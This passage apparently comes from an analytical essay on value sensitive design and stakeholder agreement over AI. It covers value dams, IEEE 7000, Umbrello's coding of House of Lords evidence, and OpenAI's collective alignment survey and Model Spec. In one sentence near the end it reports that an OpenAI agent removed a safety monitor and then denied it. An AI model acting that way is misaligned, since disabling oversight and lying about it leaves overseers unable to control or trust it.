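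Stakeholders can also agree on a requirement without agreeing on the value behind it. Van de Poel calls this an "overlapping consensus", a term he borrows from the political philosopher John Rawls. At the bank, a privacy campaigner and an anti-discrimination lawyer could both support a rule against using postcodes, but they would disagree if the bank proposed to collect data on ethnicity. Shared values are therefore neither sufficient nor always necessary for settling a design.

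### Moral overload

Sometimes values conflict even when everyone agrees on them. Van de Poel gives the example of a car that should be both safe and sustainable. A lighter car uses less energy but can include fewer heavy safety features.

Moral overload means having more obligations than one can meet. *What Do We Have to Lose?* (2019) traces the idea to Kuran, who had in mind people whose obligations exceed their physical or financial resources. Jeroen van den Hoven, Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Ibo van de Poel applied it to engineering in *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload* (2012). They drew on the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus's principle that if you ought to do A and ought to do B, but cannot do both, you have a second-order obligation to bring about a situation in which you can.

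For an engineer, this is a reason to innovate instead of choosing between values. The slides use smart electricity meters as an example. Frequent readings help the grid run efficiently but can reveal when a household is at home. A meter that showed the operator only the total for a street might provide enough information to run the grid without exposing any one household.

Designers are obliged to look for such a design, though one may not exist. This obligation also extends their responsibility to earlier decisions, when a better choice could have prevented the conflict. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) argues that many moral conflicts result from bad recent decisions, such as healthcare budget cuts that left governments with worse options once the pandemic began.

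Innovation is one of four strategies that van de Poel describes for conflicts between values. Designers can also put the values on a common scale and look for the best total, as in cost-benefit analysis. They can set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets them all. Or they can respecify a value, which means looking for another adequate interpretation of it that avoids the conflict. The bank might respecify by giving applicants a range instead of the exact limit. It might innovate by building a page where refused applicants can check whether a smaller loan would be approved, and capping the number of tries so that the limit is harder to work out.

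### Value dams and flows

A team also needs a way to narrow down its options when stakeholders disagree. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes a method called value dams and flows. The team first removes any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to (a dam). It then favours the remaining options that many stakeholders like (flows).

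Suppose the bank asks 100 people about three ways to explain refusals and treats strong objections from 10% or more as a dam.

| Option | Like it | Indifferent | Strongly object | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read applicants' bank transactions to give more specific reasons | 78 | 10 | 12 | Dam |
| Name the three main factors in the letter | 64 | 33 | 3 | Flow |
| Offer a chatbot that answers questions about the refusal | 35 | 61 | 4 | Neither |

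Reading transactions would win a vote, and it would also win by 66 to 61 if the bank subtracted objectors from supporters. Under dams and flows, the bank rules it out and chooses the letter. The bank gives up some popularity to avoid a product that a minority finds unacceptable, which makes sense if that minority cannot easily go elsewhere.

Miller and colleagues used the method in 2007 to help choose the features of a system for sharing knowledge and code in a large software organisation, and the rules for using those features. Other researchers showed patients with implanted heart devices rough mock-ups of security measures, including a tattoo of the device's password. They used dams to discard the measures that patients found objectionable. In a project on a safety app for teenagers' phones, researchers used dams to identify conditions under which the app should not collect certain data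 or pass it to parents.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. At 15%, reading transactions would not be ruled out. Friedman and colleagues report that researchers have used thresholds of roughly 7–10%, and they call the right figure an open question.

The result also depends on who is in the sample. Suppose 20 of the bank's 100 respondents are self-employed, and all 12 objectors are among them because their accounts mix business and private payments. If only 10 of the 100 had been self-employed and the same proportion had objected, there would have been 6 objectors, too few for a dam even with a 7% threshold. The bank would then have adopted an option that most self-employed applicants strongly oppose. This is a serious problem because many teams recruit through personal contacts.

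Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues object in *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems* that the method adds up responses without considering differences in power or morally relevant differences between groups. A dam can also protect the powerful: if 12 of the 100 respondents were loan officers who strongly objected to explaining refusals by phone, the rule would remove that option, however much applicants needed it. Counting objections within each group would reveal both problems, but the team would still have to judge whose objections should block an option. A dam also doesn't give stakeholders the power to veto an option, since the designers can decide not to apply it.

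### What IEEE 7000 adds

Much of this reasoning can be lost when a project changes hands. IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, fits similar steps into an ordinary engineering process. An organisation that follows it explores how and where people will use the system, elicits and ranks their values, and writes "ethical value requirements". It then treats failure to meet these requirements as a risk to manage during design. It also keeps a value register, which links each value to the requirements and design decisions that serve it.

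The bank's register would link transparency to the three factors in the letter and record why the bank chose not to print exact limits. An engineer who later wanted to shorten the letter could see its purpose, and an auditor could check whether anyone had considered the applicants' view. But the standard governs only the process, so a bank could follow every step and still rank transparency low.

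### Systems that change after design

A team can check that a conventional program meets a requirement before release and expect it to keep doing so until someone changes the code or its surroundings. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) argue in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* that machine learning undermines this expectation. Umbrello had previously used value sensitive design to look for shared values in evidence given to a parliamentary committee.

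Umbrello and van de Poel imagine a tax department that trains a neural network to pick out tax returns for extra scrutiny. The designers want it to be free from bias, so they exclude ethnicity, and then postcodes. They also make sure that the training data is representative and that the network does not copy the prejudices of experienced inspectors. The network may still behave as if it followed a biased rule. Such a bias is emergent, because nobody intended or foresaw it, and opaque, because inspecting the network may not reveal it. If the network keeps learning from the results of investigations, it may also lose a property it had at launch. Umbrello and van de Poel say that learning can "disembody" the values that designers built in.

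Many AI models do not learn while people use them, but their behaviour can still change when suppliers update them. The bank's letters could pass an audit in March and fail after a model update in April.

Umbrello and van de Poel propose three changes to the method. One is to use seven existing principles for socially beneficial AI as norms in the value hierarchy. These principles include introducing a system in small, testable steps, preventing people from manipulating the inputs, and fitting explanations to the people who receive them. Stakeholders may not think of problems typical of AI, and the list makes a team less likely to overlook them.

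Another is to distinguish values that a design promotes from values that it respects. They take the promoted values, the good the system is supposed to do, from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. These become criteria to meet as fully as possible. Respected values, such as human autonomy and fairness, become constraints that any acceptable design must satisfy. The tax department could not then justify a biased selection by pointing to the extra fraud it caught.

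The remaining change extends the method over the system's whole life. The team analyses the context, identifies values, formulates requirements and tests prototypes, then monitors the system in use and repeats the cycle when something goes wrong.

Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate their method with Corona Datenspende, an app that Germany's public health institute introduced in April 2020 to let people donate health data from their phones and smartwatches. Designers can protect privacy by using pseudonyms and deleting data, but they have less control over what people do with such an app. An employer might make it compulsory, for instance, or users might feel safer than they are and stop keeping their distance. Umbrello and van de Poel therefore recommend trials of increasing size, much like those for new drugs. They applied their method to the app only after its release, so the example shows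 what a team would have considered, but not whether the app would have been better.

Monitoring also does not settle who may change the requirements. Herrmann and colleagues found in 2026 that value sensitive design still gave stakeholders no mechanism for renegotiating values after a system's release. An engineer monitoring the bank's model can discover that the letters have become inaccurate, but only applicants can say that they no longer find three factors enough, so somebody has to give them a way to report this.

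### Choosing between values

Critics have long complained that value sensitive design offers no rule for deciding which value should take priority. *Technology Development as a Normative Practice* (2017) found that engineers still lacked a concrete rationale for prioritising values in practice. Friedman and colleagues accept in their survey of methods that no simple algorithm or checklist is enough.

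The gap matters even before values conflict, because a team has to decide which values to accept. Some stakeholders may value treating people of another race differently. Van de Poel therefore argues that designers should ask whether there are good reasons to pursue a stakeholder's value before accepting it. He suggests settling this through collective moral deliberation, rather than leaving it to designers or their clients alone. But somebody has to organise the deliberation, choose who takes part and decide when it is over, and in a company that will usually be the designers or their client.

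Other critics object that the method assumes too much about which values people share. Friedman and colleagues hold that certain values are universal, although cultures express them differently. For example, Inuit living in an igloo have conventions that secure some privacy without the separate rooms of most Western homes. Friedman and colleagues present universality as an empirical claim about only some values, and say that their list of thirteen common values is incomplete. Alan Borning, who co-wrote that account, later wrote one of the papers that van de Poel cites for the criticism.

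Even if everyone values privacy, a designer still has to find out what it requires in a particular setting, such as an igloo or a bank. A list of values does harm if a team uses it instead of asking people. But Umbrello and van de Poel point out that stakeholders may fail to mention an important value, and that the team may have missed an important group. Using the list as well as asking people is an obvious precaution against these gaps.

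Van de Poel replies that the two objections conflict, since some critics want the method to have a firmer moral basis and others think it already assumes too much. He thinks it would be a mistake to tie the method to a single moral theory, because people disagree about values and are uncertain about morality. That is a good reason not to build a theory such as utilitarianism into a design manual, but it does not help a team facing a deadline. The distinction between promoted and respected values provides part of a rule, since constraints come before objectives. It does not help when two constraints conflict, as when a bank needs data on ethnicity to check for bias and applicants do not want to give it.

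### Conflicts that design may not resolve

Thys, Gutierrez Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Negotiating AI Boundaries Through Participatory Futuring* that value sensitive design assumes better requirements and repeated redesign can reconcile conflicts, when some conflicts come from incompatible views of the world. They draw on agonistic pluralism, a political theory in which opponents accept each other as legitimate without expecting to agree.

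They suggest diagnosing a conflict before trying to resolve it, and illustrate this with universities that use AI for grading.

| Kind of conflict | Example from grading | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Resolvable: people see the issue the same way but have different priorities | Whether AI should mark objective or subjective work | Find a design that serves both sides |
| Rooted in worldview | Whether assessment should develop students' judgement or measure their competence | Negotiate a provisional arrangement |
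| About authority | Who decides the limits of AI in teaching | Settle explicitly who has what power |

In the procedure, students, instructors and administrators first map how grading works now and who controls it. They then consider four extreme futures: AI grades everything, the university bans it after cases of bias, a board approves each use, or each department makes its own rules. These futures are meant to bring out fears and red lines that an abstract discussion of values would miss. After diagnosing the conflicts, mixed groups sort cards describing uses of AI into permitted, conditional and prohibited.

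In the hypothetical example, everyone permits AI to mark multiple-choice tests. They also allow it to suggest feedback on essays if an instructor reviews the feedback and students know about it. The groups cannot agree on final grades, so they record the disagreement. Thys and colleagues invented the participants' worries and the result, so the example explains the procedure but is not evidence that real students and administrators would agree on this much.

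The criticism is only partly fair to Friedman and colleagues. They advise designers to treat most value conflicts as limits on the range of possible designs instead of either/or choices, but admit that supporting one value sometimes directly hinders another. In those cases, they recommend extensive discussion among stakeholders to find workable solutions. They say little about what to do if the discussion fails, and distinguishing kinds of conflict helps here. For example, more interviews about the wording of the refusal letter will not satisfy someone who thinks that no machine should judge whether people deserve credit.

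Designers who use value hierarchies can also decide not to build. Aizenberg and van den Hoven expect that stakeholders will sometimes find every technical option inadequate. Designers can then use the hierarchy to identify which norms and values the system would violate. Aizenberg and van den Hoven argue that a responsible designer should reject AI in that setting, much as a bridge has to meet safety standards before anyone may use it. In theory, this answers the criticism that the method always ends in a product, but the review by Delgado and colleagues found that stakeholders seldom get the chance to rule out AI.

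People sorting conflicts can disagree about what kind of conflict they face. An administrator may prefer to call a dispute over authority a matter of priorities, because a new feature could then settle it. Even when a disagreement about final grades is recorded, the university still has to decide whether to let AI award them this term. Thys and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot guarantee fair outcomes while power remains unequal, and that it needs an organisation willing to let people contest its use of AI.

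Value sensitive design needs much the same willingness. Friedman and colleagues, whose motto is "progress, not perfection", recognise that values can conflict with a company's economic objectives. They argue that the method is still useful then because it can produce an alternative design. If a standards committee claims that a protocol with poor privacy is the only reasonable choice, citizens and staff can point to one that works just as well and protects privacy better.

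It is hard to say how much progress the method brings. Van de Poel, who has spent years developing it, finds few good examples of teams that applied such an approach to several values from start to finish, with a systematic evaluation of the result. He also knows of no good way to check whether a finished design embodies the values its designers intended. The cookie project produced a working plug-in for Mozilla and showed that a browser could give people more control over cookies, but browser makers could still let their browsers accept every cookie by default.

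## What written evidence to a parliament shows about shared values

Value sensitive design began as a method for teams building a product. Umbrello (2019), in *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence Coordination by Means of a Value Sensitive Design Approach*, argued that it can also help companies, governments and the public coordinate over AI in general. He based this argument on written evidence that some of them had given to a parliamentary committee.

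The House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the UK parliament, set up its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017 to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. The committee received 223 pieces of written evidence and heard 57 witnesses, according to its report, *AI in the UK* (2018). Umbrello read all the written evidence and noted the values that writers named. Where they proposed norms or design requirements, such as checking how diverse a dataset is, he worked up the value hierarchy to infer the values behind them. He then counted how many submissions from academics, non-profits, governmental bodies and industry supported each of twelve values.

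Transparency was the most common value, with 146 reports. Umbrello concluded that very different groups share some values and that designers could use these shared values to coordinate the groups.

### A table and a chart that disagree

The paper gives the counts in both a table and a bar chart. They match for eleven of the values but not for privacy.

| Value | Academics | Non-profits | Government | Industry | Total |
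|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 62 | 27 | 13 | 44 | 146 |
| Control | 65 | 35 | 7 | 34 | 141 |
| Privacy (chart) | 46 | 36 | 8 | 37 | 127 |
| Security | 44 | 33 | 9 | 35 | 121 |
| Consent | 35 | 25 | 5 | 19 | 84 |
| Accountability | 35 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 80 |
| Responsibility | 41 | 15 | 4 | 18 | 78 |
| Diversity | 26 | 14 | 5 | 24 | 69 |
| Efficiency | 19 | 16 | 5 | 19 | 59 |
| Privacy (table) | 9 | 5 | 5 | 14 | 33 |
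| Inclusivity | 7 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 23 |
| Accessibility | 4 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 19 |
| Explainability | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 15 |

The chart's total of 127 for privacy is probably right, because Umbrello ranks privacy third in the text and a total of 33 would put it ninth. In the paper's published peer reviews, neither reviewer mentioned the mismatch between the two totals.

The choice of figures affects which values the groups seem to share. Transparency and security are among every group's top three values in the table's figures, but no value is in the top three for every group in the chart's. There, transparency is fourth among the non-profits, security is fourth among the academics, and privacy is fourth among the governmental bodies. If each group's list is extended to four values, transparency, privacy and security appear on all of them. The groups evidently raised many of the same subjects, but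 the counts are too close to support much of a ranking.

### Why the counts cannot become percentages

Umbrello does not report how many submissions each group made. Readers can still rank the values within a group, but they can't calculate what share of the group supported each one. For example, the 13 submissions from governmental bodies that supported transparency could be all of that group's submissions or, if it made 52, only a quarter of them.

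The counts limit the uncertainty if they refer only to the 223 written submissions and each submission belongs to one group. Each group must then have made at least as many submissions as its highest count, which is 65 for academics, 36 for non-profits, 13 for governmental bodies and 44 for industry. These add up to 158, so the other 65 submissions could belong to any of the groups.

| Group | Possible number of submissions | Possible share supporting transparency |
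|---|---|---|
| Academics | 65 to 130 | 48% to 95% |
| Non-profits | 36 to 101 | 27% to 75% |
| Government | 13 to 78 | 17% to 100% |
| Industry | 44 to 109 | 40% to 100% |

Overall, 65% (146 of 223) supported transparency, but no single group certainly had a majority in favour. Even the 65% is doubtful, because Umbrello also read the oral testimony. If his counts include it, the total is 280 and the share is 52%. Some organisations, such as IBM and Privacy International, gave both written and oral evidence, so he may have counted them twice.

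The groups are also rather mixed. The Lords committee listed its witnesses alphabetically, not by type. The list includes the governments of Canada, China, Japan and South Korea alongside British regulators, and there is little reason to expect them to want the same things. It also includes people with no stated organisation, but none of Umbrello's four groups is for members of the public.

### Who wrote to the committee

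The people who submitted written evidence to the Lords committee selected themselves, although Umbrello attributes the values to experts "appointed by the committee". The committee made a public call for evidence, said it wanted to hear from as many people and organisations as possible, and asked readers to pass the call on. This favours organisations that follow parliamentary business and have staff to draft a response. Many of the people AI affects were represented, if at all, by bodies such as Guide Dogs and the Children's Commissioner for England.

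The committee also suggested topics to respondents. In one of its eleven questions, it asked about the ethical implications of AI and listed privacy, consent, safety, diversity and the effect on democracy as possible topics. In the next, it asked when a relative lack of transparency would be acceptable. Anyone who answered that question had to discuss transparency, even if they thought it mattered little. The high counts for transparency and privacy therefore partly reflect the committee's interests.

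Prompting by the questions cannot explain the whole ranking, because none of them mentioned control, which came second. But Umbrello doesn't define control. A company and a patient might both want control over the data the company has collected.

A value's absence from a submission is not good evidence that its author didn't care about that value. The committee limited responses to six sides of A4 and did not expect anyone to answer every question. A start-up that used its six pages to ask for more visas for engineers could still care about privacy.

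People also write to a parliament to influence it. Google, IBM and Microsoft all told the committee they were committed to developing interpretable machine learning. They may well have meant it, and Google could point to a framework it called "Glassbox". But a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would have had good reason to write the same thing. As with the two developers deciding whether to run safety tests, a statement of support is weak evidence of what a company will do when transparency is expensive. A signed submission is still more useful than an anonymous poll in one respect, since anyone can compare it with the company's later behaviour.

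### One coder

Umbrello is the paper's only author, and he does not mention anyone else checking his coding. His method depends heavily on judgement because one requirement can serve several values. For example, he treats access to a system's source code, the main technical norm he found, as a matter of transparency, but someone could also want access to look for security flaws. He counts explainability separately, at only 15, although he says that some reports used the word interchangeably with transparency. Another coder could reasonably have combined the two.

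He also says that diversity never appeared as an explicit value and that he always inferred it from a design requirement. This is surprising because the committee had named diversity in its question about ethics.

Researchers usually deal with this problem by having two people code the same documents separately. They then calculate how far the coders agree beyond what chance would produce. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

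κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each find support for transparency in 65% of the submissions. If they assigned the label at random at that rate, they would both apply it to 0.65 × 0.65 = 42.25% of submissions and both withhold it from 0.35 × 0.35 = 12.25%, so they would agree on 54.5%. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or about 0.56, which is a little more than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

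It is doubtful that the reports "universally affirmed" sacrificing innovation for transparency where fundamental human rights were at stake, as Umbrello writes. By his own count, at least 77 of the 223 written submissions did not support transparency at all, so he can at most mean that everyone who discussed the point agreed. The Lords committee's own account of the evidence casts doubt even on that. The committee attributed a view similar to the one Umbrello describes to one witness, the law professor Chris Reed. But it also described a small minority who saw little need for intelligible AI, and others who thought it unrealistic to expect more of AI than of human decision-makers, whose reasoning can be just as hard to follow.

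### One word for rival requirements

Even a perfect count would leave an engineer unsure what to build. The Lords committee found that witnesses used "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" differently, so it chose "intelligibility" as a general term. It then distinguished technical transparency, which lets experts see how a system was put together, from explainability, which means the system can give the information and logic behind a decision.

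Reed also distinguished two kinds of transparency. In transparency before the fact (*ex ante*), someone can explain the decision-making process before anyone uses the system. In transparency after the fact (*ex post*), nobody knows the process in advance, but investigators can discover it by testing the system in the same circumstances. He argued that any law requiring transparency must specify which kind.

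The difference especially matters for deep neural networks, which pass information through many layers of processing. Even their developers may not know which factors led to a decision.

| Proposal in the evidence | What it would require | Could a deep neural network comply in 2018? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical transparency | Experts can inspect the source code | Yes, but the code may not show why it made a particular decision |
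| Transparency before the fact | Someone can explain the decision process before use | Often not |
| Transparency after the fact | Investigators can test the system again in the same circumstances | Yes, if someone has kept the same version and the inputs |
| Explainability | The system can explain the information and logic behind a decision | Not thoroughly, in the committee's view |
| Licensing by results | A critical system passes standard tests, however it works | Yes, without anyone understanding it |

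The last proposal came from seven academics at the University of Edinburgh, who considered decisions made by deep learning "completely unintelligible" and wanted regulators to concentrate on outcomes. Reed thought a lack of transparency in advance could be acceptable if the benefits to society were large and anyone who lost out could be compensated, but he wanted transparency where fundamental rights were at risk. A researcher coding the evidence could count both Reed and a campaigner for a complete ban on black boxes as supporters of transparency, but the two would disagree about whether a hospital may use a particular diagnostic system.

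Umbrello quotes Reed's distinction and accepts that the meaning of transparency depends on the stakeholders and the system's purpose, but he then conflates the two distinctions. He reports a widespread concern that technical transparency after the fact is difficult or even impossible, and recommends designing systems from the start to explain their decisions. The committee had expressed that concern about *full technical* transparency, whether before or after the fact. Reed had presented testing after the fact as a way to learn about systems that nobody could explain beforehand, and he warned that requiring explanations in advance could limit innovation. Since even a careful reader can lose the distinction within a single paper, four groups of stakeholders are unlikely to preserve it just by agreeing on the word "transparency".

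The committee's report contains better evidence of agreement than the count of 146. It listed settings where witnesses thought AI had to be highly intelligible, including the courts, weapons, self-driving vehicles and healthcare. For healthcare, it cited the medicines regulator, a health policy foundation and a university research group. Agreement between such different kinds of organisation is closer to a shared norm, although they could still disagree about what a doctor or patient needs to see.

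### What the shale gas study lacked

Umbrello calls his work an initial sketch. He acknowledges that the submissions do not represent everyone AI affects. The study is also specific to one society and culture, and it leaves out the technical investigations that value sensitive design requires. He says further research should measure what difference the method makes.

*Contested Technologies and Design for Values* (2016), a study of Dutch shale gas by Marloes Dignum and colleagues, was a precursor to Umbrello's work. As Umbrello describes it, they read policy documents on exploring for and extracting the gas from the government, non-governmental organisations and companies, and inferred the underlying values.

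Niek Mouter, Anneloes de Geest and Neelke Doorn criticised this study in *A Values-Based Approach to Energy Controversies* (2018). They argued that Dignum and colleagues could not draw out the explicit design considerations that a full analysis needs, because the Dutch government had abandoned shale gas extraction. Mouter and colleagues instead applied value sensitive design to the dispute over the Groningen gas field, where the Netherlands was already producing gas.

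The objection is good, because people can agree on safety much more easily when they aren't asked to accept a particular well at a particular depth. The document analysis still has some use, because a later design team can draw its questions from a list of values, and the documents may be the only record of what each side said before the decision.

Umbrello faced a similar difficulty because the submissions concerned AI in general, so he had no single product to examine. He suggests that a committee should first acknowledge the values its witnesses share, then consult groups it has missed, and finally work out design requirements. This is a sensible way to widen consultation, but it leaves the hardest disagreements until last.

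Unlike the shale gas study, however, the Lords inquiry produced a fairly definite norm of transparency, which the committee put to the government.

### How the government replied

The Lords committee concluded that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. For deep neural networks, this might mean delaying some uses until better methods existed. The committee also wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent AI where safety was critical, even if this made the system less powerful or accurate.

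Transparency had the highest count among governmental bodies in both Umbrello's table and his chart. In the UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), ministers agreed that transparency was important but warned that too much emphasis on it could deter the use of AI. They said that transparency was prohibitively difficult for some deep learning systems, and that in healthcare it could deny patients an important part of their care.

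The health department objected that the recommendation was too broad, because many of the most important medical uses of AI, including diagnosis, would rely on deep learning. But the committee had cited the medicines regulator, an agency of that department, among the witnesses who said healthcare AI needed to be highly intelligible. Government evidently included stakeholders with different views of transparency.

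The department preferred indirect ways of explaining black-box systems. One was to explain how much weight an algorithm gives each input. Another was to use counterfactuals, which describe what would have had to be different for the system to reach another result. For example, a patient can learn that the system would not have recommended a biopsy if the shadow on the scan had been smaller, without being shown how the network works.

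The government had a reasonable case on diagnosis. Doctors can test a diagnostic system against known results, and a patient may prefer a more accurate system even if nobody fully understands it. The argument is weaker for a refused loan or benefit, where the person needs a reason to challenge the decision. The disagreement is about which norm suits which setting, and nobody could have predicted it by counting the submissions that support transparency.

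On several other recommendations the government postponed its answer:

- The committee wanted industry to set up voluntary ways of telling people when AI was making significant or sensitive decisions about them. The government said it would raise the matter with a future AI Council, and left the choice to individual businesses in the meantime.
- The committee wanted a code of conduct for organisations developing or using AI, drawn up with some urgency. The government said that a new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would identify what measures were needed, after a consultation on the centre's own role.
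- The committee proposed a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to develop a common ethical framework. The government listed the institutions it was creating and the money it was spending, but did not say whether it would hold the summit.

The government agreed outright with the committee that a blanket AI-specific law would be inappropriate at that stage. This recommendation was easier to accept because it mostly left existing regulators in charge, although the government also promised them a £10 million fund to adapt to new technologies.

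More than two years later, another Lords committee reviewed progress. UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020) summarises its finding that there was now a clear consensus in favour of ethical AI. The committee wanted the government to move from deciding what the ethics were to instilling them in the development and use of AI systems. By this account, agreement on values came well before agreement on how to put them into practice.

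The government later adopted five principles for AI, which the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) examined. Reed and the health department could both accept one of them, "appropriate transparency and explainability", because it leaves open what is appropriate. In January 2025, ministers in a different government agreed that the UK needed AI-specific legislation. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), they promised to consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models.

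## What surveys show about agreement between groups

A survey can reach people who would never write to a parliamentary inquiry, and researchers can put the same question to several groups and compare the answers. But the format of the question can make two groups seem to agree more or less than they do.

### A thousand people and OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to find out whether they agreed with the Model Spec. About a third lived in the United States. All participants had to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

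Participants, who did not read the Spec, each saw between 5 and 20 requests that a user might send to a chatbot, on subjects where the best reply was a matter of opinion. They ranked four replies to each request and gave their reasons. In one example from *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later OpenAI analysis of the same survey, a user asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. In another, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued.

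OpenAI then gave the Spec to one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, and told it to rank the same four replies by how well they followed the Spec. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time.

A ranking of four replies contains six pairs. If the ranker orders them A, B, C, D and a participant orders them B, A, C, D, the two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, or 83%. A random ranking would agree with the participant's on half the pairs on average. So if OpenAI counted pair by pair, as Hitzig and colleagues later did, 80% is three-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

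Even that may overstate how much people agreed with the Spec itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker had been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it applied the Spec. It may have ranked some replies higher because people tend to like them, whatever the Spec required. Researchers could check this by having the same model rank the replies without the Spec and measuring how far agreement fell.

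Agreement between groups was high on fairness, objectivity and expressing uncertainty. The groups differed mostly over limits on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

After cleaning the data, Hitzig and colleagues also had an average of only about 17 participants for each of their 986 requests. If 11 out of 17 randomly chosen people prefer a reply, true support could plausibly be from about 41% to 83%. The survey can therefore show broad patterns across many requests, but it is weak evidence of what people want in any particular conversation, and weaker evidence of how Kenyans and Americans differ over it.

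### What OpenAI adopted and refused

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into amendments to the Spec. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted amendments and tested whether the ranker then agreed with participants more often. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the amendments, and a model checked them against participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to recognise an indirect hint of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. However, the second method would not work for a million participants, because no researcher could read that many responses.

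OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally and was least likely to accept changes to the Spec's highest-ranking rules. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarises three of the outcomes.

| What participants supported | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad or unspecified audience | Adopted | The existing wording was ambiguous |
| Political content tailored to particular audiences | Refused | It could allow individualised political targeting on a large scale |
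| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI wanted more research and product development first |

OpenAI updated the Spec on 12 September 2025. In its *Model Release Notes*, it credits the survey with several improvements, including those to the sections on staying within bounds and on seeking the truth with the user.

Judging a single reply is different from setting a rule, which helps explain the refusal. Suppose a user asks for a letter persuading dairy farmers to support a water bill. A participant who sees only that letter may reasonably think the chatbot should write it. But a rule permitting such letters would also let a campaign send a different message to each of a million voters. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out using its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, and the participants had no reason to think about scale.

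The objection that respondents overlooked the wider effects is fair, but it is also convenient, because a company can raise it against almost any unwelcome result. OpenAI could have told participants about mass targeting and asked them again. It acknowledges that asking people directly is the only way to know what they think of a proposed change, and that it did not check its final proposals with them.

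This counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation because OpenAI kept every decision. But OpenAI published the responses and its reasons for overruling them, so outsiders can dispute those reasons. Outsiders can't do the same for Anthropic's talks with religious scholars, because those talks are confidential.

### The Spec after October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

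The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found that the red lines had not changed and that the order of authority between OpenAI, developers and users was fundamentally the same. The principle behind refusing tailored political content therefore remained.

Much of what participants had agreed with also survived the rewrite. Honesty is now one of the five values, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should approach questions objectively unless someone asks it to take a side. But these principles were in the Spec before the survey, so their survival is not evidence that the survey had any influence. The survey mostly added clearer wording, and OpenAI changes wording more freely than anything else in the Spec, where Mowshowitz found a great many line edits.

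The company also decides what counts as a value. It retired most of the Spec's guidance on style, which Mowshowitz says included whole sections on loving humanity and being curious. He objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

Changing the Spec does not by itself change the product. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. A week before the update, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. People who agree with the Spec's rules on honesty may therefore still get a model that breaks them.

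OpenAI continues to seek public input. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in. With the October update, OpenAI also invited people to say where they disagreed with the new balance.

### Experts and the public

OpenAI compared the public's views with a document, while *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) compared them with the views of people who work on AI. In 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts, whom it found through the programmes of AI conferences.

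| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| They want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
| They worry more that government regulation will not go far enough than that it will go too far | 56% | 58% |

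The gaps of 39 to 52 points are all in what the groups expect AI to do. On control and regulation, the groups are within two points of each other. An engineer who expects AI to improve her job and a clerk who expects it to replace his may value job security equally. Better evidence about jobs could bring their views closer, but it would do little to resolve a disagreement about how much job security matters.

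Agreement that regulation may be too weak is also easier to reach than agreement on a particular law, as the Lords committee found with transparency. Experts disagree among themselves too. In Pew's expert sample, 63% of the men expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of the women. Pew collected these answers more than two years ago, when far fewer people had seen AI do a day's work unaided, so opinions may have changed since.

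An older survey, *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022), asked about values directly. It questioned 743 people chosen to represent the US population, 755 online crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners. Practitioners considered responsible-AI values less important than the representative sample did, and emphasised different ones. This suggests that a development team's priorities are a poor guide to the public's, even when the team takes ethics seriously. The survey is weak evidence about what developers prioritise today, because it included only 175 practitioners and predates ChatGPT.

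### Thirteen values for a chatbot's hidden instructions

Most chatbots follow a system prompt, a set of instructions from the company that users usually cannot see and that takes precedence over what they type. System prompts are unusually easy to change. In July 2025, xAI edited the one for its chatbot Grok several times within a week, removing and restoring permission to be "politically incorrect".

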